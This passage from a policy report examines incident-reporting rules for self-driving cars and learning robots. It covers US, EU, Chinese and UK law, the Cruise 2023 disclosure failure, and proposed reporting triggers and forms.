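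That objection applies to written reports that involve an engineer, managers and a lawyer for each event. It is much weaker if the fleet's software automatically produces a file listing every event that meets a numerical definition. NHTSA could begin with one or two definitions, such as braking above a set force, and ask for full reports on only a sample of the events.

### Turning the order into a rule

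NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. If it publishes a proposed rule, the public will be able to comment on who must report and what they must report, questions NHTSA largely treated as outside the scope of the 2026 renewal. The agency also says it will keep considering the 30-second window as it works on the rule. A permanent rule would give companies more certainty, since the order requires reporting only until April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it.

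Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes a separate NHTSA plan to set requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, with tests to measure that behavior, before President Trump's term ends. A company that passed those tests would still have to report its crashes.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Companies testing in California used to report their autonomous miles and disengagements each year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required it. Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

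California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. The California DMV concluded that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The reports also left out Waymo's commercial service, the largest operation in the state, because companies only had to report on vehicles under a testing permit. That service drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

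A company can also report fewer takeovers by testing on easy roads. Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs a takeover every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 1,000 miles in a city centre. If each drives 100,000 miles, one entirely in the suburbs and the other entirely in the city centre, the first will report 5 takeovers and the second 100.

| | Mostly suburbs | Mostly city |
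|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected takeovers | 14.5 | 90.5 |
| Miles per takeover | about 6,900 | about 1,100 |

The first company looks six times better, but the second is learning far more about the conditions that cause trouble.

A company can also report fewer disengagements by having its drivers intervene late. Suppose a test car gets into 100 doubtful situations and would resolve 95 of them by itself. A cautious driver takes over in all 100, while one who waits until the car is clearly failing takes over in only five, with less time to prevent a crash in each. Waiting cuts the reported disengagements by 95% but increases the risk of a crash. A driver who isn't watching the road, like the operator in Tempe, may report no disengagements before the car hits someone.

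Discouraging takeovers also reduces the useful training data a fleet collects. A safety driver should never have to consider how a takeover will look in a public ranking. Companies can still use takeover counts internally to compare two versions if the routes and the instructions to drivers stay the same.

### California's new measures

The California DMV is phasing in the replacements.

| Measure | What companies report |
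|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilised vehicles | Each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely |
| Hard braking | Each time a car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
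| Miles travelled | The total distance driven |

In California, the mileage requirement fills the main gap in the federal data, and it covers commercial services as well as tests. The state also now requires crash reports in the federal format under every type of permit, and will keep requiring them even if NHTSA withdraws its order.

The reports on immobilised vehicles should be especially useful, because the DMV previously learned of these events only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked emergency services or was on rail tracks, and whether several cars stopped at the same time.

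However, the definition leaves out cars that eventually drive away by themselves. The Assembly committee's paper gives the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example of immobilisation, but also notes that the Waymos eventually completed their trips. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for advice from remote staff, and then drove on, would apparently not count. Counting any stop in a traffic lane that exceeds a set time, such as five minutes, would close this gap.

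The braking measure requires little judgement because software can find these events in the logs. A car braking at exactly 5 m/s² would take 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, or about 7 mph. Companies must also report where the car braked and what kind of object it reacted to, which helps identify false alarms. Braking for a false alarm can be dangerous. In 2023 NHTSA investigated Cruise over hard braking that had led to rear-end crashes, and closed the case after a software recall.

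The braking rule applies only to vehicles under a testing permit and excludes streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where many robotaxi encounters with pedestrians and cyclists happen. It therefore provides little information about how a commercial service drives in a city centre.

System failures are the measure closest to the old disengagements. Companies and others who commented on the draft rules preferred this measure because it leaves out routine takeovers. But a car can drive dangerously when nothing has malfunctioned, as Waymo's cars did when they passed stopped school buses. If a test driver takes over because the software has misjudged a cyclist's path, one company may call that a system failure and another may not. The DMV could reduce this inconsistency by publishing worked examples and checking a sample of unreported takeovers against the recordings.

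Police officers provide some information that doesn't depend on a company's judgement. They can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

### Reporting rules elsewhere

A United Nations working party has drafted a global technical regulation for automated driving. It was still a proposal when NHTSA asked for comments in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The UN's earlier guidelines treat in-service monitoring and reporting as part of assessing a vehicle's safety, along with audits, track tests and road tests. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the authority can then check whether a vehicle performs on the road as its manufacturer said it would. NHTSA doesn't approve cars in advance, so it uses crash reports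 mainly to look for defects.

China's national trial rules for road tests, issued in 2021, set a shorter deadline than NHTSA's. A company had 24 hours to tell the local authorities about a crash that killed or seriously injured someone, and then had to send a written analysis of the cause within five working days of the official decision on who was responsible. NHTSA's form requires a description of the crash but not an analysis of its cause. Combining a quick first notice with a later explanation would suit fleets that learn from their own data, because engineers often need to replay a crash in simulation before they know which part of the software to correct.

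## Reporting injuries and near misses involving robots

Robots have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash-reporting order for self-driving cars. Makers and users instead have to report some injuries under general workplace and product-safety laws. Different laws apply to a humanoid that hospitalizes a warehouse worker in Ohio and one that hospitalizes someone at home in France. Neither law specifically requires the report to state which software version the robot was running or whether a person was controlling it.

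| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Software version required | Autonomous or remote control required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace rule | Employer | A worker's death | 8 hours | No | No |
| US workplace rule | Employer | A worker's hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours | No | No |
| US consumer-product rule | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer | A dangerous defect or hazard | 24 hours | No | No |
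| EU product-safety regulation | Manufacturer | Death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in use for robots) | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death | 10 days | Yes, in the draft form | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in use for robots) | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious harm to health or property | 15 days | Yes, in the draft form | No |

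### US workplaces

The eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, the government's online text of the rule, sets the US deadlines for reporting workplace injuries. Employers report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the deadlines run from when they learn of the injury. According to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*, even small employers that don't have to keep routine injury records must report.

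OSHA's rule on reporting deaths and severe injuries leaves out many injuries. Employers must report a death only if it happens within 30 days of the incident, and a hospitalization, amputation or loss of an eye only if it happens within 24 hours. OSHA's *A summary of the Fatality and Severe Injury and Illness Reporting Requirements* defines hospitalization as formal admission for care or treatment, so if a robot breaks a worker's wrist and the emergency department sends the worker home in a cast, the employer doesn't have to call OSHA. The rule covers only employees, so it doesn't apply to a customer whom a robot knocks over in a shop.

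A robot's maker has no duty to report under this rule unless its own staff get hurt. So it may never hear about an injury at a customer's site, even though the same policy is running on hundreds of other robots. Makers should require customers, by contract, to report injuries to them the same day.

### Robots sold to US households

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household robots. Companies must tell the CPSC about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if nobody has been hurt. If a home robot pours boiling water beside a child's hand because of a fault in its policy, that near miss could require a report.

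A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. But CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* allows a company that is truly uncertain to spend a reasonable time investigating first. Uncertainty is common with learned policies, because a spill could come from bad training data, a worn gripper or an unusual kettle. A company could be investigating in good faith while its other robots keep pouring. The CPSC encourages companies to report potential hazards before they finish investigating, which is the safer choice for a fleet that shares one model.

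### EU product-safety law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023) requires manufacturers to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, whether permanent or temporary. They report through an online portal to the authorities of the country where the accident happened. The report must identify the product by type and number and describe the circumstances, if known. Authorities can request more information, but manufacturers don't have to provide details such as the software version unless asked.

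The regulation covers products that consumers use or are likely to use, including those supplied as part of a service, such as a rented household robot. It doesn't cover a robot that only factory staff use. Much of the regulation doesn't apply to products that have their own EU safety law, such as machinery, but the duty to report accidents still does. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) confirm this, so a home robot's status as machinery doesn't exempt a company from reporting an accident.

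### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then moved machinery, including robots, to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and Article 73 is not one of them. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

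The amendments also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, to December 2, 2027 for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Robot makers therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 for now. A robot that recognizes the faces of passers-by might be covered from December 2, 2027.

The European Commission's earlier *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is still useful because the new machinery requirements have to reflect Article 73. It counts a temporary loss of a bodily function as serious harm, so the broken wrist that is never reported to OSHA would probably qualify. Its test for property damage fits robots less well. Damage is serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of its purchase price. Read literally, that could include every drinking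 glass a robot breaks, although under the draft, companies should also consider the scale and monetary value of the harm.

The draft also affects how a company retrains its robots after an injury. A provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hinder an investigation, such as by updating the software, changing its configuration, modifying logs or overwriting training data. Fleet operators routinely do several of these things. A company that trains on a rolling window of recent attempts, as the AgiBot and Tsinghua team did, could within a day lose track of which data the policy had learned from. The company can avoid delaying an urgent fix by sending a short first notice, since Article 73 allows incomplete initial reports.

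The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has fields for the software and firmware versions and for whether the operator was a professional user, but none for whether the robot was acting autonomously or under remote control. An investigator could learn that from the form only if the company mentioned it in the free-text description.

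### China's humanoid measures

In June 2026 two Chinese national agencies ordered local governments and state-owned companies to test robots and other embodied AI in factories, logistics, shops and healthcare. Caixin Global (2026) reported a target of more than 10,000 humanoid robots in commercial use by the end of the year.

Officials have also begun to set standards and track individual robots. The Henan government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes standards for model training and deployment, with safety and ethics standards that cover a robot's whole life. A new platform gives each humanoid a unique identity from development to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*.

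None of these measures appears to set a deadline for reporting injuries or require accident reports to state the software version and who was in control. China's general workplace rules, in force since 2007, give the head of a business one hour to report an accident. The new identity system could still become a good basis for incident reports if the platform also recorded each robot's software history, because a serial number identifies only the machine, and a fleet operator can replace the policy on it every two weeks.

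### Injuries on record

Most known robot injuries involve industrial arms that repeat programmed movements. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with the death of Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford factory in Michigan, in 1979. A robot that fetched parts from shelves killed him after he went in to collect parts by hand. Layne (2023), of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017, many of them during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents, which caused 93 injuries, in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022.

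Individual OSHA cases, collected in an online register called The Machine Record, show how these accidents happen:

- In June 2017 a worker entered a robot's enclosure to adjust some guide rails. The robot started its next cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor, puncturing the worker's chest (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*).
- In March 2018 a 63-year-old adjusted a sensor, had the robots restarted and watched two normal cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the arm came down and killed them (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*).
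- In February 2019 a worker who was troubleshooting a laser went into the machine and closed the safety door behind them. The robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines (The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*).

All three workers had gone in to fix or adjust something. These cases are weak evidence about learned policies, but they suggest where to look for injuries in newer fleets. A technician who walks up to a stuck humanoid is in much the same position, usually without the protection of a fence or safety door.

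Much less public information is available about incidents involving humanoids. Kowal (2026) reported in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* that a humanoid accidentally kicked a child during a martial-arts show in China, apparently without lasting harm. Viewers can't tell from video of the kick whether the robot was following a fixed routine, using a learned policy or under remote control, and each would need a different fix.

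In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to CNBC, he said he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods. If the refrigerator incident happened as he described, OSHA's severe-injury rule would not have required a report, because no worker was injured.

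### Why the record is incomplete

Besides the gaps in the severe-injury rule, OSHA's national severe-injury data excludes most states that run their own workplace-safety programmes, including California, where Figure is based. Researchers have to find robot cases by searching written descriptions, so they can miss a case if the employer wrote "machine" instead of "robot".

Accidents at public shows are more likely to become known than those in private homes or test laboratories, because spectators film them. Research papers provide little of the missing information. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. These studies can improve a robot's design, but they don't show how often robots in use hurt people.

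The missing cases could soon add up. If China's 10,000 humanoids each worked 2,000 hours a year and injured people at a rate of 0.115 cases per 100,000 hours, a tenth of the US private-industry rate, they would injure about 23 people a year. That would be an excellent safety record, but still enough cases to reveal a shared fault if someone collected them in the same format.

### When to report contact

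A robot has to touch things to work, so "any impact" can't be the trigger for a report. Under that rule, a company with 1,000 robots that each touched 1,000 objects a day would have to file about 30 million reports a month. A useful trigger has to depend on who or what the robot touched, whether the task required it, and how hard the contact was.

Contact is planned if the current step of the task requires the robot to touch that person on that part of the body. A robot that hands someone a mug may brush their fingers, but it has no reason to touch their face. The triggers below use this distinction and keep the two deadlines from NHTSA's order. The numbers in the triggers are starting points for testing.

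| Report | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Within five days | Death, or an injury that needs more than first aid |
| Within five days | Unplanned contact with a person's head or neck |
| Within five days | A robot falls within 2 metres of a person, or drops something sharp, hot or heavier than 2 kg there |
| By the 15th of the next month | Any other contact with a person above the force limit |
| By the 15th of the next month | Someone takes over or presses the emergency stop to prevent harm |
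| By the 15th of the next month | More than $1,000 of damage to someone else's property |
| Monthly count only | Lighter contact with people, other falls and drops, and automatic stops |

To set the force limit, a company could start from the industrial guidance in ISO/TS 15066, which allows up to 140 newtons of sustained force on an adult's hand. Homes need a lower limit because children live there. The monthly count should also include contacts below the limit, grouped by force, so that the company can spot a policy that has learned to press just below it.

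Automatic stops are better counted than reported individually, because they often mean that a safeguard worked. Tangermann reported that Agility's Digit 5 can drop to its knees when a person comes near. If the company had to file a report every time, it would have a reason to make the robot less cautious. A sharp rise in the count after an update would still deserve investigation.

These triggers should produce a manageable amount of work. The fleet of 1,000 robots imagined earlier had 30 contacts above its force limit in two weeks, or about 64 a month. At two hours per report, those would take about 130 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a month. Software could reduce that time by finding most of the events and filling in half of the form.

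A robot maker should have to search for these events, though NHTSA's order does not require carmakers to do so. The company should check its logs every week for high forces, falls and emergency stops, and treat a complaint from a resident or worker as notice of an event even if the sensors recorded nothing.

### A form for learning robots

The first four rows below adapt fields from self-driving crash reports, and the rest cover problems specific to robots that learn from their own data.

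| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| Control status | Autonomous, teleoperated, shared, paused or off, for each of the last 30 seconds |
| Software | Versions of the policy, the safety software and any remote-control tools, with the date of the last update |
| Operating limits | Whether the place, task, object and people present were within the approved limits |
| Narrative | What happened, with logged facts kept apart from witness accounts and the company's own conclusions |
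| Earlier robot action | The last thing the robot did to the object involved, and when |
| Contact | Body part, peak force, duration and speed, and whether the contact was planned |
| Falls and drops | What fell, its weight, and the distance to the nearest person |
| Remote operator | What the operator could see, the network delay, and who moved last |
| Training data | Not uploaded, uploaded, or used to train a named version, with the label the recording received |

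The training-data field matters because a harmful attempt can look like a success. If the company has already trained on the recording, deleting the file doesn't undo its effect on the policy. The company should keep a protected copy for investigators and exclude the original from further training until someone has checked the label.

The EU's reporting system for the most powerful general-purpose AI models has some features worth copying. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers send an initial report with what they know, then a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. They can group similar incidents, and they include any near-miss data that may be connected. A robot maker could file one report for 20 similar drops, listing the robots and versions involved.

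### Four test cases

These invented events test whether the triggers and the form work:

1. **Handover.** A factory robot hands a mechanic a wrench, and its gripper presses lightly on the mechanic's fingers with a force of 15 newtons.
2. **Drawer.** A remote operator guides a household robot as it closes a drawer. The drawer traps a resident's fingers with 170 newtons of force for a second. The fingers are sore but need no treatment.
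3. **Fall.** A humanoid in a warehouse is carrying a 12 kg box when a knee motor fails. It falls 40 centimetres from a worker and touches nobody.
4. **Kettle.** A household robot leaves a full, hot kettle at the edge of a worktop and returns to its charger. Twenty-five minutes later, a child pulls the kettle down, and a hospital admits the child with burns.

| | Report | Control status | Training data | Duty under current law |
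|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Count only | Autonomous | Uploaded, labelled a success | None |
| Drawer | Monthly | Teleoperated | Uploaded, labelled a success | Probably none, unless it reveals a defect |
| Fall | Five days | Autonomous | Not uploaded | None under OSHA's severe-injury rule |
| Kettle | Five days | Off at the time of the injury | Used to train the current version | EU accident report; CPSC report if it reveals a hazard |

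The handover example shows that the triggers don't apply to normal work. The drawer incident would be easy to miss without a force measurement, because the robot completed its task and nobody needed a doctor. The recording of it is also a human demonstration, so a policy trained to copy it could learn to push harder when a drawer meets resistance.

A useful narrative of a near miss that could have killed someone might read: "At 14:06 the robot was walking on a dry, level floor with a 12 kg box. Its left knee motor lost power. The robot tried to kneel but fell to its left within a second. A worker was standing 40 centimetres from where it landed. The robot had detected her three seconds earlier. We do not yet know why the motor failed." An investigator could compare this with accounts of falls at other sites without guessing which parts the company had inferred.

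The kettle is the hardest case because a robot can leave a hazard behind and be switched off by the time someone gets hurt. A 30-second window works for cars because a crash usually follows soon after the driving error. For the kettle, the earlier-action field links the burn to the robot's decision 25 minutes before. The company should then search the fleet's recordings for other hot objects left near an edge, including those that nobody has knocked over.

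## Disclosing incidents fully to regulators and the public

In October 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, filed its crash reports on time but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The public record of what followed is unusually detailed because Cruise (2024) released an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

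### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman crossed Fifth Street against a red light and paused in the road. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either.

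The car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second and drove on with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet. Just before the impact, its lidar could detect only her raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. Cruise's cars pulled over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. This car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising that. It finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them.

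### What Cruise told officials and reporters

The first news stories and the fire department's statement blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting these accounts. They did not yet know about the dragging, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in Cruise's 77-member incident channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. Senior leaders had discussed it by about 7 a.m. Before the first federal meeting, according to notes, a company lawyer thought the movement was the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise still planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and wait for questions.

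| Audience on October 3 | What Cruise presented | Whether the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that kept cutting out | Not in the meeting, but Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Probably the full video, with glitches; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | No, the DMV heard about it from another agency |
| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m. | A summary by phone; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered the video | No, Cruise sent the video on October 19 |
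| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Yes, because they asked why the car moved again |
| Reporters, into the afternoon | A video that ended around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | No |

At the NHTSA meeting, both sides agreed that nobody should move a car with a pedestrian underneath it, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that its car had done so. The city meeting went better only because the connection worked and the officials asked questions. Two of the four Cruise employees there were seeing the full video for the first time.

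Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency required details from before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report. The paralegal sent it for approval to several people, including the lawyer who had called the dragging the biggest issue, and nobody added it. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It disclosed the dragging only in its third report, in November, after General Motors urged it to.

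Cruise's leaders also decided not to correct their public statement, partly to avoid more news coverage. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6 after hearing about it from a local politician. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had failed to disclose it.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would make little sense in a cover-up. That doesn't excuse Cruise for continuing to give reporters a statement its leaders knew was wrong.

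The law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those at General Motors. The firm also did not interview the regulators, so it heard only one side of each disputed meeting.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge went further than the law firm's finding. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a fine, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. They gave Cruise credit for publishing the law firm's investigation and for no longer employing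 the people responsible.

### What each failure cost

| Cost | Cause |
|---|---|
| $8 million settlement with the woman, reported by SFist (2024) | Driving |
| Recall of 950 driving systems | Driving |
| $112,500 penalty from the Public Utilities Commission | Disclosure |
| $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | Disclosure |
| $500,000 criminal fine | Disclosure |
| Departure of 11 employees linked to the briefings | Disclosure |
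| Suspension of the California permits | Both |

The penalties for poor disclosure came to about $2.1 million. General Motors expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring Cruise, so the penalties equaled less than a day of those savings. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it closed the company's driverless service in its home city.

It is less clear whether the crash ended Cruise's robotaxi business. GM (2024) stopped funding the business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Those reasons are credible, since Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Losing its permits probably hurt the business too.

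The California Public Utilities Commission suggested a penalty of $112,500 after Cruise had offered to pay $75,000. Claims Journal (2024) described the suggested penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, as the maximum. A daily penalty gives companies a reason to correct the record quickly, but this one was too small to matter much to a company of Cruise's size.

NHTSA's consent order, a settlement with binding conditions, was probably more useful. It required Cruise, for at least two years, to report its mileage, fleet size and traffic violations, and to summarise software updates likely to affect driving. Other companies with learning fleets could publish the same information without waiting for a scandal.

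### Tesla's confidential narratives

Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company can ask to keep three fields out of the public data: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the crash narrative. NHTSA withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the request. These fields matter particularly for a fleet that learns, because without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a crash happened before or after a fix.

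In February 2026 Tesla was the only driverless operator that redacted every crash narrative, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs. That May, Tesla released all 17 of its robotaxi narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported that most of the crashes were not the driving system's fault, so the redactions had mainly hidden evidence in Tesla's favour.

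The redactions had also hidden two crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Readers could not have found these from the rest of the form. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla first listed a remote operator in the driver field for its later Houston crash, and had left the field blank or listed someone in the car in its other reports.

Public incident narratives can also help other companies. Walford describes a Tesla report from Dallas in which a driverless car turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain. Waymo had recalled its cars over collisions with chains and gates the year before. One crash is weak evidence that the two companies' cars share a flaw, but other developers can now test for it.

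Tesla's change did not cover customers' cars. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla still redacted details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving. They asked NHTSA why it allowed this.

### Voluntary safety figures

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, crash list and research papers, so outsiders can check and dispute its claims. For example, Walford reports that a Hunter College analysis found a higher rate of serious crashes for Waymo than for New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers. The analysis compares driving in different cities, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same streets, but the published data makes such disagreements easier to settle.

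Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways and combines data from different software versions. It also can't reveal dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as passing stopped school buses. Waymo disclosed the school bus problem in its December 2025 recall report, but a monthly list of serious traffic violations would have revealed it earlier.

Voluntary figures can also mislead. Citing a Reuters investigation, the senators criticised several choices in Tesla's claims about Full Self-Driving:

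- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that deployed an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that includes milder crashes.
- It compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are older on average and have less safety equipment.
- It counted a crash only if the system had been on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30.
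- It relied on data sent by the car, which a severe crash can cut off.

Each of these choices would tend to make the system look safer, so a company that publishes a safety rate should also publish its definitions and enough data for others to recalculate the rate.

### Why companies keep incidents secret

Companies' most common legal argument is that an incident report could reveal trade secrets. That may be true if the report includes source code, training methods or detailed sensor logs. The argument is much less convincing for a plain account of what a machine did in public, especially since four of Tesla's competitors already publish such accounts.

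Lawyers also worry that an early statement will help the other side in court. They can reasonably advise a company not to guess at causes or accept blame before it has investigated. But the injured person's lawyers would learn from the recording anyway that the car moved 20 feet after the impact. Because the company left this fact out of a federal report, it faced a criminal case as well as the civil one.

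Companies also fear being misread. Cruise had good reason to, since the first news stories blamed it for a collision that the Nissan driver caused. Cruise could have corrected those stories and disclosed the dragging in the same statement: "A human driver hit the woman and threw her in front of our car. Our car hit her, stopped, and then moved about 20 feet with her underneath. We are investigating why."

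Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold a recording. Cruise's chief executive reportedly wanted to spare viewers the sight of the woman's injuries. A company can avoid showing such injuries by describing the event fully in words and giving the video only to investigators. Robot makers will often need to do the same with recordings made in homes.

### Laws that require candour

US law makes it a crime for robot makers, as well as car companies, to falsify a record to obstruct a federal agency. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult when dozens of employees each knew part of what happened.

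Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for authorised self-driving companies and licensed operators to give false safety information or withhold information they must provide, with heavier penalties if the failure leads to death or serious injury. Prosecutors can also charge the person a company has nominated to answer for its information. At Cruise, by contrast, Quinn Emanuel found that no one had taken on that responsibility.

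The Act also provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes and reduce risks, without assigning blame. They could question both a company and its regulators, which Cruise's law firm did not do. SFist reported that California regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation of their own.

Britain's new duties are not yet fully in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, but it depends on detailed regulations, and the government aims to have the complete system in place in the second half of 2027. The offences apply only to companies that hold an authorisation or licence under that system.

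### Who should hear about a robot incident

Cruise needed permits, so California could stop it from driving. Most robot makers need no permit to operate, so they often have no equivalent authority to report incidents to, but several other groups need the information.

| Who | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Customers with the same robot or software | Stop the task, keep people away or refuse an update |
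| Workplace inspectors | Inspect the site and order the employer to fix hazards |
| Product-safety agencies | Seek a recall and warn the public |
| Insurers | Compare incidents across customers and require safeguards |
| Injured people and their families | Get suitable treatment and decide whether to claim |

After any emergency response, the maker should notify customers first, because they can act within minutes. If a robot crushes someone's hand in one warehouse, the operators of every other site running the same policy need to know that day. A large buyer can write this duty into its contract, along with a right to see the recording and the software version. Households lack this bargaining power, so they depend more on the law and on what the maker chooses to publish.

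Reporting a hazard to a regulator doesn't necessarily warn the public. US law restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission can release from a company's hazard report until the company agrees or the agency takes certain formal steps. A robot maker should therefore publish its own notice.

Confidential settlements and purchase contracts can stop the parties from disclosing incidents. These agreements should always allow both sides to report hazards to authorities and other users. Insurers can help by making such terms a condition of cover.

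Humanoid makers mostly publish specifications, demonstration videos, endurance runs and sometimes research papers on how often their robots complete tasks. Waymo publishes its crashes alongside the miles its cars drive, but no major humanoid maker appears to publish injuries and near misses alongside the hours its robots work, so buyers have to ask for those figures.

### A disclosure checklist for incidents

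Most of these steps would have been easy for Cruise to take, and several follow Quinn Emanuel's recommendations.

| Step | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| Ask on-site and remote staff what they noticed before the first briefing | Nobody interviewed the remote staff until a week later, when one recalled seeing and hearing bumps |
| Describe the whole event in words, until the machine is still and the person is free | Staff relied on the video |
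| Send the full recording and check that the recipient could watch all of it | The video cut out, and nobody filled in the gap |
| Give everyone the same core facts | City officials learned about the dragging, but state regulators did not |
| List what is still unknown, and set a date for the next update | The second federal report stated that there was nothing new |
| Correct earlier statements with everyone who received them | Reporters kept receiving the false statement |
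| Have a safety engineer and a lawyer sign each report | A paralegal filed the second report without a lawyer's review |
| Keep one person in charge until the investigation ends | Leaders disbanded the crisis team in less than 24 hours |

For a robot, the account should also cover who or what was in control, any earlier action that led to the harm, and which other robots run the same software version.

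### A disclosure checklist for retraining

A company should also disclose what it changed when it retrains its robots, even if nobody has been hurt. Customers need to know what data changed, what the robot now does differently and what the company tested. Suppose a maker has retrained its factory robots to stop dropping metal brackets. Its notice to customers might look like this.

| Item | Example |
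|---|---|
| Version | 15, replacing 14 |
| Data changed | Added 2,000 recordings of bracket handling from three factories, including 300 remote takeovers |
| Behaviour changed | The robot grips harder when a part starts to slip |
| Tested | 1,000 lifts each of brackets and plastic clips, on real robots, with both versions |
| Results | Dropped brackets fell from 11 to 2; crushed clips rose from 1 to 9 |
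| Not tested | Oily parts, glass, and handing parts to people |
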